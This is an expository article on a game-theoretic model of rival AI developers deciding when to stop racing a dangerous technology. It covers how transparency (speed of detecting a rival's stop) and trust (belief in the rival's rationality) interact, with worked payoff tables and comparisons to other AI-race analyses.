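# Transparency and trust between rival developers of a dangerous technology: when they reinforce each other and when they trade off

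## The race, the shared danger and the two remedies

Rival developers of a dangerous technology can both keep going even when each wants to stop. The danger falls on everyone, so one developer stopping does little good if the other continues, and the one that stops falls behind in the market. Two possible remedies are transparency, which lets each developer see sooner whether the other has stopped, and trust, which gives each more reason to believe that the other is rational and would stop too. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study both remedies in one game-theoretic model and find that transparency and trust reinforce each other under some conditions and trade off under others.

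The example that prompted the model is artificial intelligence. In January 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, spoke at the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in, and he answered, "I think so." On another panel, Hassabis said he would like a slightly slower pace. Amodei said he would too, and that it would be "better for the world", but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down.

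According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, the sides Amodei meant were geopolitical adversaries, above all China. He was "very confident" that he and Hassabis could work out the competition between themselves. So he expected cooperation from one rival and doubted it from another, although both were building much the same technology. Before he could expect it from both, there might have to be a change in what the rivals can see of each other or in what they believe about each other.

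In July 2026, Semafor reported, Hassabis called for a US standards body and for a slowdown that the leading labs could coordinate if major risks came to light. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee. Companies in democracies would then coordinate with each other, and coordination with authoritarian governments would follow. He described the evaluators as the key step for making any commitment verifiable, so his plan relies on transparency. In November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had nevertheless delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage of that essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six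 Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

### The race in outline

Fudenberg and Koh reduce the race to two developers. Both advance at the same steady speed, so a developer's technology level equals the time it has spent racing. Either may stop at any moment, and stopping is permanent. A developer that has stopped keeps its technology and continues to earn from it. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

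The *frontier* is the most advanced level that either developer has reached. While the frontier moves, disaster can strike at a rate λ, called the *hazard*, and would permanently end both developers' profits. If the hazard is 0.1 a year, the chance of surviving further racing is about 90 per cent for one year, 37 per cent for ten years, and below 1 per cent for fifty. If nobody ever stops, disaster eventually arrives with probability one, an outcome called *ruin*.

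In this model, the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. It is as if disaster strikes when the frontier crosses some unknown level. Once both developers have stopped, no risk remains. These assumptions are strong, since systems already in use can also do harm and a company that has paused can start again, but they keep the incentives easy to see.

They also make stopping alone unattractive. The hazard depends only on the frontier, so it is just as high with one developer racing as with two. A developer that stops alone gives up further progress, loses profit as its rival pulls ahead, and remains exposed to the full risk of disaster for as long as the rival continues. It gains only the chance that the rival will notice and stop too.

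How much of an obstacle this is depends on the size of the risk. When the risk is low relative to the extra profit from further progress, each developer prefers to continue regardless of what the other does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh describe the high-risk case as a problem of coordination, not competition.

### Stopping or racing, in numbers

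A small game illustrates the difference. Two developers, A and B, each choose once, at the same time, whether to stop or race. The payoffs are invented, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 10, 10 | 1, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both developers stop, each gets safe profits worth 10. If only one races, it earns more per year than its rival, but the danger remains, so racing is worth 6 to it and the developer that stopped gets 1. If both race, each gets 3, because they collect profits until disaster comes.

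An *equilibrium* is a pair of plans such that neither developer can do better by changing only its own plan. Both stopping is an equilibrium here, since a developer that switched to racing would get 6 instead of 10. Both racing is also an equilibrium, since a developer that switched to stopping would get 1 instead of 3. In a third equilibrium, each developer stops with probability one third and otherwise races. Game theorists call this kind of game a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only by working together.

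If the payoff from racing against a stopped rival rises from 6 to 12, as might happen with a less dangerous and more lucrative technology, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Racing yields 12 rather than 10 if the rival stops, and 3 rather than 1 if the rival races, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is what Transformer called the executives' situation. Hassabis's answer at Davos fits either game, because in both games the developers do better under a pause that binds everyone than if they all race. The games differ in whether a developer would still want to race if it were certain its rival would stop, and his answer leaves that open.

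Enough confidence that the rival will stop makes stopping worthwhile in a Stag Hunt, but no amount of confidence does so in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) observe in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that any change to the payoffs or beliefs that solves a Prisoner's Dilemma would also solve a Stag Hunt, but not vice versa. They add that repeated dealings can make a Prisoner's Dilemma more like a Stag Hunt, because the prospect of retaliation makes betrayal less profitable.

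The Stag Hunt in the table above has a safe equilibrium, but not all of its equilibria are safe. Two sensible developers could end up at 10 each or at 3 each, depending on what they expect of one another, so a regulator would still need to steer those expectations. Suppose, though, that a lone stopper received 4 instead of 1. Stopping would then be the better choice against a racing rival (4 against 3) as well as against a stopped one (10 against 6). Both stopping would be the only equilibrium, and the regulator could rely on the developers' self-interest.

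### Transparency as speed of detection

In the race, unlike in the table, a developer can see its rival stop and respond. Fudenberg and Koh define transparency as the rate ω at which a developer detects its rival's stop. The delay before detection is random and averages 1/ω, and perfect transparency means no delay. If ω is 4 a year, the average delay is three months, but about 14 per cent of stops would still be undetected after six months.

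The signal has no false alarms, so a developer that receives it knows its rival has stopped, but not when. A developer that has received no signal can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived.

This is narrower than the everyday idea of transparency. A company counts as transparent if rivals would quickly notice a halt, even if it keeps nearly everything else secret. Publishing its safety tests and spending plans would not be enough if a rival could not tell whether its next model was in training. The evaluators in Amodei's plan would raise ω if they could confirm a halt and report it to competitors, though he gives them wider duties, such as checking safety practices and reporting incidents.

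### Trust, and what it is trust in

Trust is the probability p that each developer assigns to its rival being rational. The alternative is a *never-stopping type*, which races on whatever happens and is called a "crazy type" in the literature. Fudenberg and Koh adapt the idea from David Kreps and Robert Wilson's 1982 work on firms that may have a reputation for irrational toughness. Fudenberg and Koh often express trust as odds, ℓ = p/(1−p), so a 90 per cent chance of a rational rival gives odds of 9 and a 50 per cent chance gives odds of 1. A developer that did not believe in the danger, or whose government had forbidden it to stop, would look the same to its rival as a "crazy" one, so the label should not be taken too literally.

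The rational developer in the model cares only about its own profits, and it cares about disaster because a disaster would end those profits. It makes no promises, and trusting it means only believing that it will stop when stopping is more profitable than continuing.

Askell and colleagues use the word differently. They studied whether AI companies would keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety while competing, and by trust they meant the probability that a company assigns to the other *cooperating*. (They note that this is not the only definition.) Write q for that probability. Let a be the payoff when both cooperate, b the payoff from cooperating alone, c the payoff from exploiting a rival that cooperates, and d the payoff when neither does. Cooperating is then rational if

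q·a + (1−q)·b > q·c + (1−q)·d.

If "cooperate" means "stop", the first table has a = 10, b = 1, c = 6 and d = 3, and the condition holds whenever q is above one third. Askell and colleagues list five things that favour cooperation, all of which appear in the inequality: more trust (a higher q), a larger shared gain from cooperating (a higher a), less exposure if the other side fails to reciprocate (a higher b), less advantage from exploiting a cooperator (a lower c) and a worse shared outcome if nobody cooperates (a lower d). For example, raising b from 1 to 2 lowers the required trust from one third to one fifth.

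A developer's belief that its rival will stop (q) can differ from its belief that the rival is rational (p). In the equilibrium where both developers race, each may be certain that the other is rational (p = 1) and correctly expect it to race (q = 0). Goodwill can make q higher than p, because a developer that put the public interest ahead of its profits might stop even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a rational profit-seeker would not. A promise to stop, if the rival believes it, also raises q, but it doesn't change the payoffs the promiser will face when it has to decide. Amodei's confidence that he and Hassabis could work things out sounds more like q than p, and so does much public talk of trust between AI companies.

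Askell and colleagues also argue that trust interacts with the other factors. What a company reveals about its intentions and actions affects how far others trust it, and trust can then grow or unravel as each company responds to signs of confidence or suspicion in the other. When companies move in turn, they restate trust as two conditional beliefs: how likely the other company is to cooperate if I do, and how likely it is to refuse if I refuse. This version is closer to the race, where a developer that stops wants to know whether its rival will follow. Fudenberg and Koh keep ω and p separate, so they can vary one while holding the other fixed. This separation also means that a visible stop cannot improve a company's general reputation for good faith, as it might in practice.

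Rationality is *common knowledge* when each developer is rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. The whole chain matters because a gap even a few steps along can be enough to keep the developers from stopping. Suppose that A and B are both rational and both know it, but A thinks that B doubts A's rationality. In the first table, B would race if it put A's chance of stopping below one third. If A thinks B's doubts are that strong, it will expect B to race. Racing is then the right choice for A given its beliefs, even though neither developer is reckless or thinks the other is.

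### Complements and substitutes

Asking whether two remedies "work together" can mean two things, because economists use *complements* and *substitutes* in two senses. One concerns the benefit of adding a little more of a remedy, and the other concerns how much of it is needed to reach a given result.

The same two inputs can be complements by one measure and substitutes by another. If a vegetable plot's harvest in kilograms equals units of water multiplied by units of fertiliser, each extra unit of fertiliser adds 2 kg with 2 units of water and 4 kg with 4 units. Water raises the return to fertiliser, so the two are complements when judged by returns. But a gardener who wants exactly 12 kg needs 6 units of fertiliser with 2 units of water, and only 3 units of fertiliser with 4 units of water. Water reduces the amount of fertiliser needed, so the two are substitutes when judged by the amount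 required.

Using more of one input can also increase the amount needed of the other. If heavy watering washes nutrients out of the soil, a gardener who waters more has to add fertiliser just to get the same harvest. In this sense, water and fertiliser are complements.

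## Where the race stops when both are complete

Suppose each developer sees immediately when the other stops, and it is common knowledge that both are rational. Transparency and trust are then complete, yet the developers may still race for a long time. Fudenberg and Koh show that in every equilibrium the developers push the frontier at least as far as a monopolist would, but never past a ceiling that depends only on profits and risk.

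### When further progress stops paying

A developer at technology level x, with a rival at level y, earns profit at the rate π(x, y). It discounts future profit at a rate r, so a safe profit of 100 a year for ever is worth 100/r today, or 1,000 if r is 10 per cent. The hazard λ(t) depends on t, the frontier's current level. Each developer chooses when to stop so as to maximise its expected discounted profit,

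∫ e^(−rs) · (chance of no disaster by time s) · π(own level at s, rival's level at s) ds,

added up from the start of the race into the indefinite future.

What matters for the decision is the *own-progress gain*, α(x, y), which is the proportional rate at which a developer's profit grows with its own progress while its rival stands still. (Formally, it is the derivative of log π with respect to x.) Take a developer whose rival has already stopped. If it stops too, the danger ends and its profits are worth π/r. If it races on for a short time dt, it earns π dt in the meantime. It then has a profit stream larger by the proportion α dt, but it has run a risk λ dt of losing everything and has waited for a time dt. Leaving out terms in dt², racing on is worth

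π dt + (π/r)(1 + α dt − λ dt − r dt) = π/r + (π/r)(α − λ) dt.

The profit earned along the way exactly offsets the cost of waiting, so the developer should keep racing while α exceeds λ and stop when it no longer does. With α at 8 per cent a year, λ at 5 per cent and a business worth 1,000, another month of racing adds about 6.7 and puts about 4.2 at risk.

Since r drops out, a more patient company would not stop any sooner. A developer following the rule would also accept a great deal of danger. If a year of progress would double its profit, racing for that year breaks even when the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. A developer that also valued the lives at stake would stop earlier.

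Fudenberg and Koh call their assumptions "fairly mild". They assume that the hazard never falls as the frontier advances and that expected profits are finite. They also assume that a rival's advance never lowers a developer's gain from its own progress, so a developer with a rival close behind has at least as much reason to press on as one with a distant rival. Finally, they assume that the gap between α and λ shrinks steadily while the rival stands still, so progress that is no longer worthwhile never becomes worthwhile again. An AI company might dispute the assumption about the hazard, because it rules out progress that makes the technology safer.

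### Why no equilibrium passes the ceiling

The *ceiling*, τR, is the first level at which α(t, t) is no greater than λ(t). A developer would stop there if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level. Fudenberg and Koh compare this to the choice of a firm that always believes its rival is about to stop. Such a firm overestimates the profit from advancing, because its rival advances too and takes back part of the gain, but even this firm would stop at the ceiling.

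The *floor* is the first level at which α(t, 0) is no greater than λ(t). A monopolist would stop there, since its only rival has made no progress.

The proof that the race never passes the ceiling starts with the last developer still racing. Suppose A has stopped at or below τR, and B reaches τR alone. B's own-progress gain is no greater than it would be if A were also at τR, and in that case the gain does not exceed the hazard. Going further would only make the gain smaller relative to the hazard, so B stops at once.

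Suppose both developers are still racing at τR and A plans to continue. If A stopped instead, B would see it immediately. B would then be the only developer still racing, so it would stop too, and A would earn π(τR, τR) a year in safety. If A continues, its best outcome is for B to stay at τR, because any advance by B cuts A's profit and may prolong the danger. But even if B stays there, continuing is worth less to A than stopping, so a plan to continue cannot be part of an equilibrium.

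A needs both transparency and trust to stop first. Transparency lets B learn of A's stop before the frontier moves any further, and trust lets A predict that B will then stop too. A doesn't need a promise from B or an agreed date. If B might take six months to notice, or might be a type that never stops, A could no longer count on safe profits after stopping first, and this proof would fail.

### Why stops are either spread out or simultaneous

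The floor holds because the last developer to stop will race at least that far. Its rival has stopped at or above the starting level, so its own-progress gain is at least as large as a monopolist's. The frontier could end up below the floor only if both developers stopped at the same moment.

However, a joint stop below the floor would defeat itself. Suppose both developers plan to stop at level 1 and the ceiling is 3. If A delays its stop by a day, it sees B stop and can then race on alone for as long as that benefits it. A loses almost nothing by waiting, and the lead it can build is worth much more. B can reason the same way. This rules out a joint stop anywhere below the ceiling, because until a developer reaches the ceiling, it always wants to go a little further when a rival at the same level has just stopped.

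So either both developers stop together at the ceiling, or they stop at different times, both before reaching it. One developer cannot stop early while the other continues to the ceiling, because by continuing too, the first would have better technology and face no more danger.

A developer may drop out early and let its rival pull ahead because its own level affects how far the rival will go. A leader far ahead of a rival that has stopped may have little left to gain and stop sooner, which shortens the danger for both. The developer that drops out early gives up profit for that safety. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium by naming one developer in advance as the first to stop and letting it choose its best date, given how the other will respond. Depending on the market, that date is either early or at the ceiling. The developer that stops second does at least as well as the one that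 stops first, so each would be happy to let the other stop first.

### A race in numbers

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two developers compete for shares of a prize. A developer at level x has a prize that grows in proportion to e^(gx), and it keeps a share

e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy)),

where y is its rival's level. The share sensitivity γ measures how strongly a technological lead turns into market share. With γ = 1, a lead of one unit gives the leader 73 per cent. The hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate κ, so λ(t) = λ₀e^(κt).

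When the developers are level, the own-progress gain is g + γ/2. Setting this equal to the hazard gives the ceiling:

τR = (1/κ) · ln[(g + γ/2)/λ₀].

With g = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, the own-progress gain is 0.8. The hazard rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in about 3.47 units of time, which is the ceiling. Against a rival still at the start, the gain is 0.3 + 1/(e^t + 1). The hazard reaches that gain at about 1.91, which is the floor. If one developer is named to stop first, both stop together at the ceiling.

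In this example, the hazard accumulated on the way to the ceiling is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.4 = 1.5, which means a 78 per cent chance of disaster before anyone stops. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates of the danger from AI, but they show that complete transparency and trust can end a race without making it safe.

If the two developers could bind themselves to a common stopping level, they would choose a much lower one. When they advance together, each keeps half the market and its profit grows at only 0.3, because the 0.5 it gains from its own efforts to win share is cancelled by the 0.5 it loses to its rival's efforts, a loss called *erosion* (β). They would agree to stop when the hazard reached 0.3, at a level of about 1.01, having run a 22 per cent chance of disaster. This level is below the floor, so the developers go past it in every equilibrium.

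The same formulas show how the floor and the ceiling move when one number changes and the others stay at their original values.

| | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 1.91 | 3.47 | 78% |
| Equal shares whatever happens (γ = 0) | 1.01 | 1.01 | 22% |
| Share sensitivity doubled (γ = 2) | 1.60 | 4.68 | 94% |
| Faster prize growth (g = 0.5) | 2.61 | 4.02 | 86% |
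| Initial hazard doubled (λ₀ = 0.4) | 0.94 | 1.73 | 63% |
| Hazard growth doubled (κ = 0.8) | 1.22 | 1.73 | 53% |

Fiercer rivalry (a higher γ) raises the ceiling but has a mixed effect on the floor. A developer racing alone can win market share when γ is moderate, but when γ is high, even a short lead gives it nearly the whole market and leaves little more to gain. At γ = 2, a developer named to stop first drops out early, so the frontier stops below the ceiling.

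A higher hazard lowers both levels. In this example, doubling the initial hazard even reduces the overall chance of disaster before the ceiling, from 78 to 63 per cent, because the developers stop in half the time. This result depends on the model's assumption that developers know the hazard. If they underestimated a more dangerous technology, they would face the greater danger without stopping earlier.

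The gap between floor and ceiling can also be small. Fudenberg and Koh add cost-cutting technology to a standard model of two firms choosing how much to produce. With one set of values, the floor is 0.51 and the ceiling is 0.59. A larger market lowers both in that example, because cost cuts add proportionally less to profits that are already high.

### The competitive phase and the coordination phase

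Below the ceiling, the race is in a *competitive phase*. A developer that sees its rival stop still prefers to go on, so faster detection and more trust cannot produce a joint stop. One developer may drop out early to shorten the race, as described above, but the other will keep going for a while. Past the ceiling, the race is in a *coordination phase*, in which each developer would stop if the other did. With complete transparency and trust, the developers never enter this phase, because they stop at the ceiling at the latest.

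The two phases correspond roughly to the two games introduced earlier. In the numerical race, the developers would not want to stop, even under a binding agreement, up to a level of 1.01. Between 1.01 and 3.47 they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both would gain from a binding stop but each would break a voluntary one. After 3.47 they are in a Stag Hunt. A single race can therefore pass from one game to the other as the hazard grows.

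The competitive phase ends sooner only if the payoffs change. If the developers in the example agreed to split the market equally whatever happened, the ceiling would fall from 3.47 to 1.01. A government could also enforce a stop. It would need transparency to catch violators, but the developers would stop racing because of the threatened penalty.

### Which phase AI developers are in

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the policy research organisation RAND modelled two countries racing to build AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to managing risk. The country that finishes first receives F, and the other receives a smaller payoff, S. If either accelerates, both lose K because of the added danger.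 If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance of finishing first is x, which is less than one half.

Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(F − S) > K,

and a coordination game like the Stag Hunt if the inequality goes the other way. For example, let F be 100, S be 20 and x be 0.3. Accelerating is then worth an extra 0.2 × 80 = 16. Both countries accelerate if K is 10, but both can hold to the baseline pace if K is 25. If the rival is already accelerating, a country bears K whatever it does, so it always prefers to accelerate too.

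Despite the title, the model allows for both games. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if both judge the rewards of being first to outweigh the risks, and that their interests favour cooperation if both judge the risks to be greater. Caution can also last in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the countries choose again each round and earn enough from incremental AI. Suppose K is 10 and each round has a 90 per cent chance of ending without the breakthrough. Two countries that each pick one pace permanently can then both stay cautious, provided caution earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. Countries that can change pace can also threaten to accelerate in response to a breach, but only if they can detect one. Fudenberg and Koh's developers cannot make this threat because they stop permanently.

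*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, is more pessimistic. Its model starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage.

In August 2026 a philosophy teacher argued the opposite case in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The essay disputes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that any arms-control equilibrium around superintelligence would be "extremely unstable" in a tight race, and Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". In its model, each side gets 0 if neither builds superintelligent AI. If the winner of a race keeps control of its AI, it gains W and the loser loses W. With probability q the winner loses control, and both sides lose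 D.

If only one side builds, its expected payoff is (1 − q)W − qD. Building is worse than a mutual pause when this is negative, which happens when

q > W/(W + D).

Above that threshold the game is a Stag Hunt, and below it a Prisoner's Dilemma. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, close to Ash's figure. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it is to lose the race does not affect the threshold, although people often cite fear of losing as a reason to race. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

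This formula agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's stopping rule when both use the same stakes. A company that could double its profits by advancing, and would lose them all in a disaster, has W = D and a threshold of 50 per cent, as in the earlier example. So an executive who put the risk at 15 per cent would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma if they counted only the company's profits, but in a Stag Hunt if they counted human extinction as nine times as bad as winning is good. Much of the dispute is about what the people in charge think they stand to lose. A commenter on the essay pointed out that leaders may also have more to gain than the essay allows, since they may hope superintelligence will save them from ageing and death.

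Several other writers reject the Prisoner's Dilemma for different reasons. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the international race a "trust dilemma". They argue that the assumptions usually used to justify racing also imply a high risk of war, loss of control of the AI and damage to liberal democracy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the case for racing has the form of a Prisoner's Dilemma but disputes its payoffs, arguing that the rewards may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, goes further and doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish developer. If she is right, a developer might do better to stop even while its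 rival races, and the coordination problem would disappear.

The number of competitors also matters. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that firms in a market below a critical size expect to gain from reaching human-level general AI, while firms in a larger market race even though they expect success to have negative value. Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

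Firms in the smaller market resemble developers in the competitive phase, since each has reason to want the technology whatever the others do. Firms in the larger market race only because the others do, which is closer to the coordination phase. The comparison is loose because these firms choose how to spend their resources, not when to stop. But here too, a company that credibly commits to going slower and more safely can lead its competitors to slow down, which can leave them all better off.

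The critical size also affects how a regulator should treat computing power and other inputs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources may make development safer by leaving more to spend on safety, so limiting access to computing power could increase the risk.

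## What slow detection does when rationality is not in doubt

The developers stop at the ceiling because each can count on the other to see its stop at once. If detection takes time, a developer that stops first may wait months or years for its rival to follow. Fudenberg and Koh assume that rationality is common knowledge and that each developer detects the other's stop after a random delay averaging 1/ω. When detection is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, even though each developer knows that the other would stop if it saw its rival stop. When detection is faster, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but the stop can come well past the ceiling.

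### What happens to the developer that stops first

Suppose A stops at a level past the ceiling while B, having received no signal, keeps racing. A's technology stays at that level, so A loses profit as B pulls ahead, and A is still exposed to disaster.

This lasts until B detects the stop. B immediately stops too, because past the ceiling the hazard exceeds what B gains from its own progress. B can't tell from the signal when A stopped, but it would make the same choice whatever the date. The danger ends, and A earns a safe profit for ever, although less than it was earning when it stopped.

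B's immediate response depends on an assumption that Fudenberg and Koh add here: once the own-progress gain of two level developers falls below the hazard, it stays below. Below the ceiling, B might continue for a while after detecting the stop.

### A race with constant rates

To see how much delay matters, Fudenberg and Koh use a race in which a developer's profit is

e^(α · own level − β · rival's level).

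The gain from a developer's own progress is then α and the erosion is β, at every level the developers reach. A monopolist has the same proportional gain from progress as a developer with a close rival, so the floor and the ceiling coincide. With instant detection, both developers would stop at that shared level in every equilibrium, so any racing beyond it must come from the delay in detection.

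The hazard λ is constant and higher than α, so the developers are in the coordination phase from the start. This setup is best read as the later part of a race that has already reached its ceiling. Every future payoff is proportional to current profit, so a developer that has received no signal faces the same decision on any date as long as its rival's plans are the same.

The calibration is r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. If the unit of time is a year, a year of a developer's own progress raises its profit by 65 per cent and a year of its rival's progress cuts it by 22 per cent. Racing for a year carries a 63 per cent chance of disaster. These numbers are illustrations, like those in the earlier race. (Fudenberg and Koh also state the condition r > α − β, which their own calibration does not meet. The values below don't need it, because a hazard above α already keeps them finite.)

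### What racing and stopping are worth

Take a developer whose current profit is 1 a year. If both developers race forever, its profit grows at α − β, while discounting and the risk of disaster reduce the value of future profit at the rate r + λ. Adding up all future profit gives the value of racing forever:

V_R = 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18.

If the developer stops and its rival never notices, its profit no longer grows at α but still erodes at β, and the hazard continues. The value of stopping unanswered is

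V_S(0) = 1/(r + λ + β) = 1/1.35 ≈ 0.74.

If both stop now, the profit of 1 is safe for ever and is worth 1/r = 10.

Stopping first lies somewhere between 0.74 and 10. The developer begins with the prospects of one that has stopped unanswered. When its rival detects the stop, each unit of remaining profit becomes worth 1/r instead of V_S(0). That improvement comes after a random delay, during which discounting, disaster risk and erosion reduce its value at a combined rate of r + λ + β. Averaged over all possible delays, the reduction leaves a fraction ω/(ω + r + λ + β). So the value of stopping first is

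V_S(ω) = V_S(0) + ω[1/r − V_S(0)]/(ω + r + λ + β).

The table gives this value for several average delays, along with the chance, λ/(λ + ω), that a disaster happens before the rival detects the stop.

| Average delay | ω | Value of stopping first | Chance of disaster before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detection | 0 | 0.74 | 100% |
| 15 years | 1/15 | 1.18 | 94% |
| 5 years | 0.2 | 1.94 | 83% |
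| 1 year | 1 | 4.68 | 50% |
| 3 months | 4 | 7.66 | 20% |
| 1 month | 12 | 9.06 | 8% |
| 1 week | 52 | 9.77 | 2% |
| No delay | unlimited | 10 | 0% |

### The minimum transparency

Stopping first beats racing forever when V_S(ω) exceeds V_R. Setting the two equal and solving for ω gives the minimum transparency:

ω̄ = rα/(λ − α + β) = 0.05/0.75 = 1/15.

In this calibration, stopping first is therefore worthwhile whenever the average delay is under 15 years. The limit is this high because a joint stop is worth eight and a half times as much as endless racing, so even a small chance of reaching one can justify the sacrifice.

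ω̄ is the level of transparency at which stopping first becomes a better gamble than racing. It falls far short of making the developers safe, because at ω̄ disaster happens before the rival notices in 15 cases out of 16.

A more dangerous technology lowers ω̄, which is 1/7 when the hazard is 0.6, 1/15 when it is 1, and 1/35 when it is 2. Extra danger reduces the value of both racing and stopping first, but it reduces the value of racing more, because a developer that keeps racing is exposed for as long as the race lasts, while one that stops first is exposed only until detection. With ω held at 1/15, both options are worth 1.18 when the hazard is 1, and doubling the hazard cuts the value of racing to 0.54 and the value of stopping first to 0.69.

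A high enough hazard makes stopping first worthwhile, however slow the detection. But when detection is very slow, the developers may have a reason to stop only when they have little time left. With an average delay of 100 years, the hazard would have to exceed 5.25, at which point they could expect disaster within about ten weeks.

Greater erosion also lowers ω̄. A developer that has stopped suffers while its rival pulls ahead, but one that races forever suffers from its rival's progress for longer. Doubling β to 0.5 lowers ω̄ to 1/20. A larger gain from a developer's own progress raises ω̄, since the developer collects that gain only while it races.

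Impatience raises ω̄ too. The discount rate r had no effect on the ceiling, but it matters here because a developer that stops first accepts lower profit now in the hope of safe profit later. If r were 1 instead of 0.1, the longest acceptable average delay would fall from 15 years to 18 months. An executive who cared mainly about the next year or two would need much faster detection than an owner who planned to keep the company for decades.

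### Below the minimum, racing confirms itself

Suppose the average delay is 20 years, so ω is 0.05 and stopping first is worth 1.07. If A expects B to race until it detects a stop, A's best plan is to race as well. A could plan to stop at some later date σ, but its payoff from that plan would be

V_R + e^(−0.85σ) · [V_S(ω) − V_R].

The bracket is negative, so the plan is worth less than V_R whatever the date. Delaying the stop makes the loss smaller, and never stopping avoids it altogether. B reasons the same way. Each developer correctly predicts what the other will do, neither stops, no signal ever arrives, and the outcome is ruin.

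Fudenberg and Koh prove this for the general model as well as for the exponential race. In the general model, ω̄ is the level of transparency below which stopping first would not be better than racing forever at any date. They also point out that endless racing is only the worst equilibrium, and that equilibria in which both developers stop still exist.

The best of these is an immediate joint stop. If A expects B to stop today, A gets 10 by stopping today too. If A keeps racing, its profit grows at 0.5 while it runs a hazard of 1, so it does worse than by stopping. A doesn't have to see B stop, because it can predict that B will. So if rationality is common knowledge, two developers that agreed on a date could stop together with hardly any monitoring, provided each expects the other to keep the agreement. Slow detection makes ruin possible, but only if the developers expect each other to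 race.

The choice resembles the Stag Hunt introduced earlier, with a payoff of 10 if both stop and 1.18 if they race forever. Transparency raises the payoff of a developer that stops while its rival is still racing. In the earlier table, raising that payoff from 1 to 4 made both stopping the only equilibrium. Here, raising V_S(ω) above V_R also rules out endless racing, but the developers still choose when to stop and may stop late.

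### Above the minimum, every equilibrium stops eventually

In the exponential race, endless racing is an equilibrium whenever ω is at or below 1/15. Fudenberg and Koh show that when ω is higher, both developers stop in finite time in every equilibrium, unless disaster comes first.

The proof is by contradiction, starting from an equilibrium with a positive chance that both developers race forever. Once A has raced for a very long time without a signal, B would almost certainly have reached any definite date on which it had planned to stop. So either B has already stopped and A hasn't detected it, or B will almost certainly race until it sees A stop. A should stop in the first case because the hazard exceeds its own-progress gain, and in the second because V_S(ω) is greater than V_R. A would therefore not race forever, which contradicts the starting assumption.

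A "finite time" can be a long time. Suppose both developers expect to stop together T years from now. If A waits until then, its technology keeps pace with B's. If A stops now, B will follow when it detects the stop or on the expected date, whichever comes first. When T is short compared with the detection delay, stopping now does little to shorten the danger and leaves A behind, so A prefers to wait.

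Setting ω at 0.1, above the minimum, rules out the equilibrium in which disaster is certain. But the same payoffs still support a joint stop as late as 4.35 years into the race, by which time the chance of disaster is about 99 per cent. Both developers would have done far better to stop at the start, but neither could gain by stopping early on its own.

### The war of attrition

Even when stopping first is better than racing forever, each developer would prefer the other to stop first. A *war of attrition* is a contest in which each side gains by outlasting the other, but waiting harms both. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced it in 1974 to study conflicts between animals. In their August revision, Fudenberg and Koh describe the race with delayed detection as a war of attrition because both developers want everyone to stop, but neither wants to stop first.

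The players may randomise. In *Mixed Markov-Perfect Equilibria in the Continuous-Time War of Attrition (2024)*, a randomised strategy specifies the conditions under which a player stops at once and the rate at which it stops otherwise. A positive rate gives the other player a reason to wait a little longer, since its opponent might give in at any moment.

How long a developer will wait depends on the prize for outlasting its rival and on the cost of delay. Suppose A stops first and B follows on detecting it, after an average of 1/ω. During that time, B's profit grows by about α/ω in proportion, while A's shrinks by about β/ω. Both then have safe profits, which are worth 1/r per unit. When detection is fast, the advantage of stopping second is therefore about

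(α + β)/(rω) = 7.5/ω.

With an average delay of a month, this comes to about 0.6, compared with 10 for an immediate joint stop. With an average delay of a day, it comes to about 0.02.

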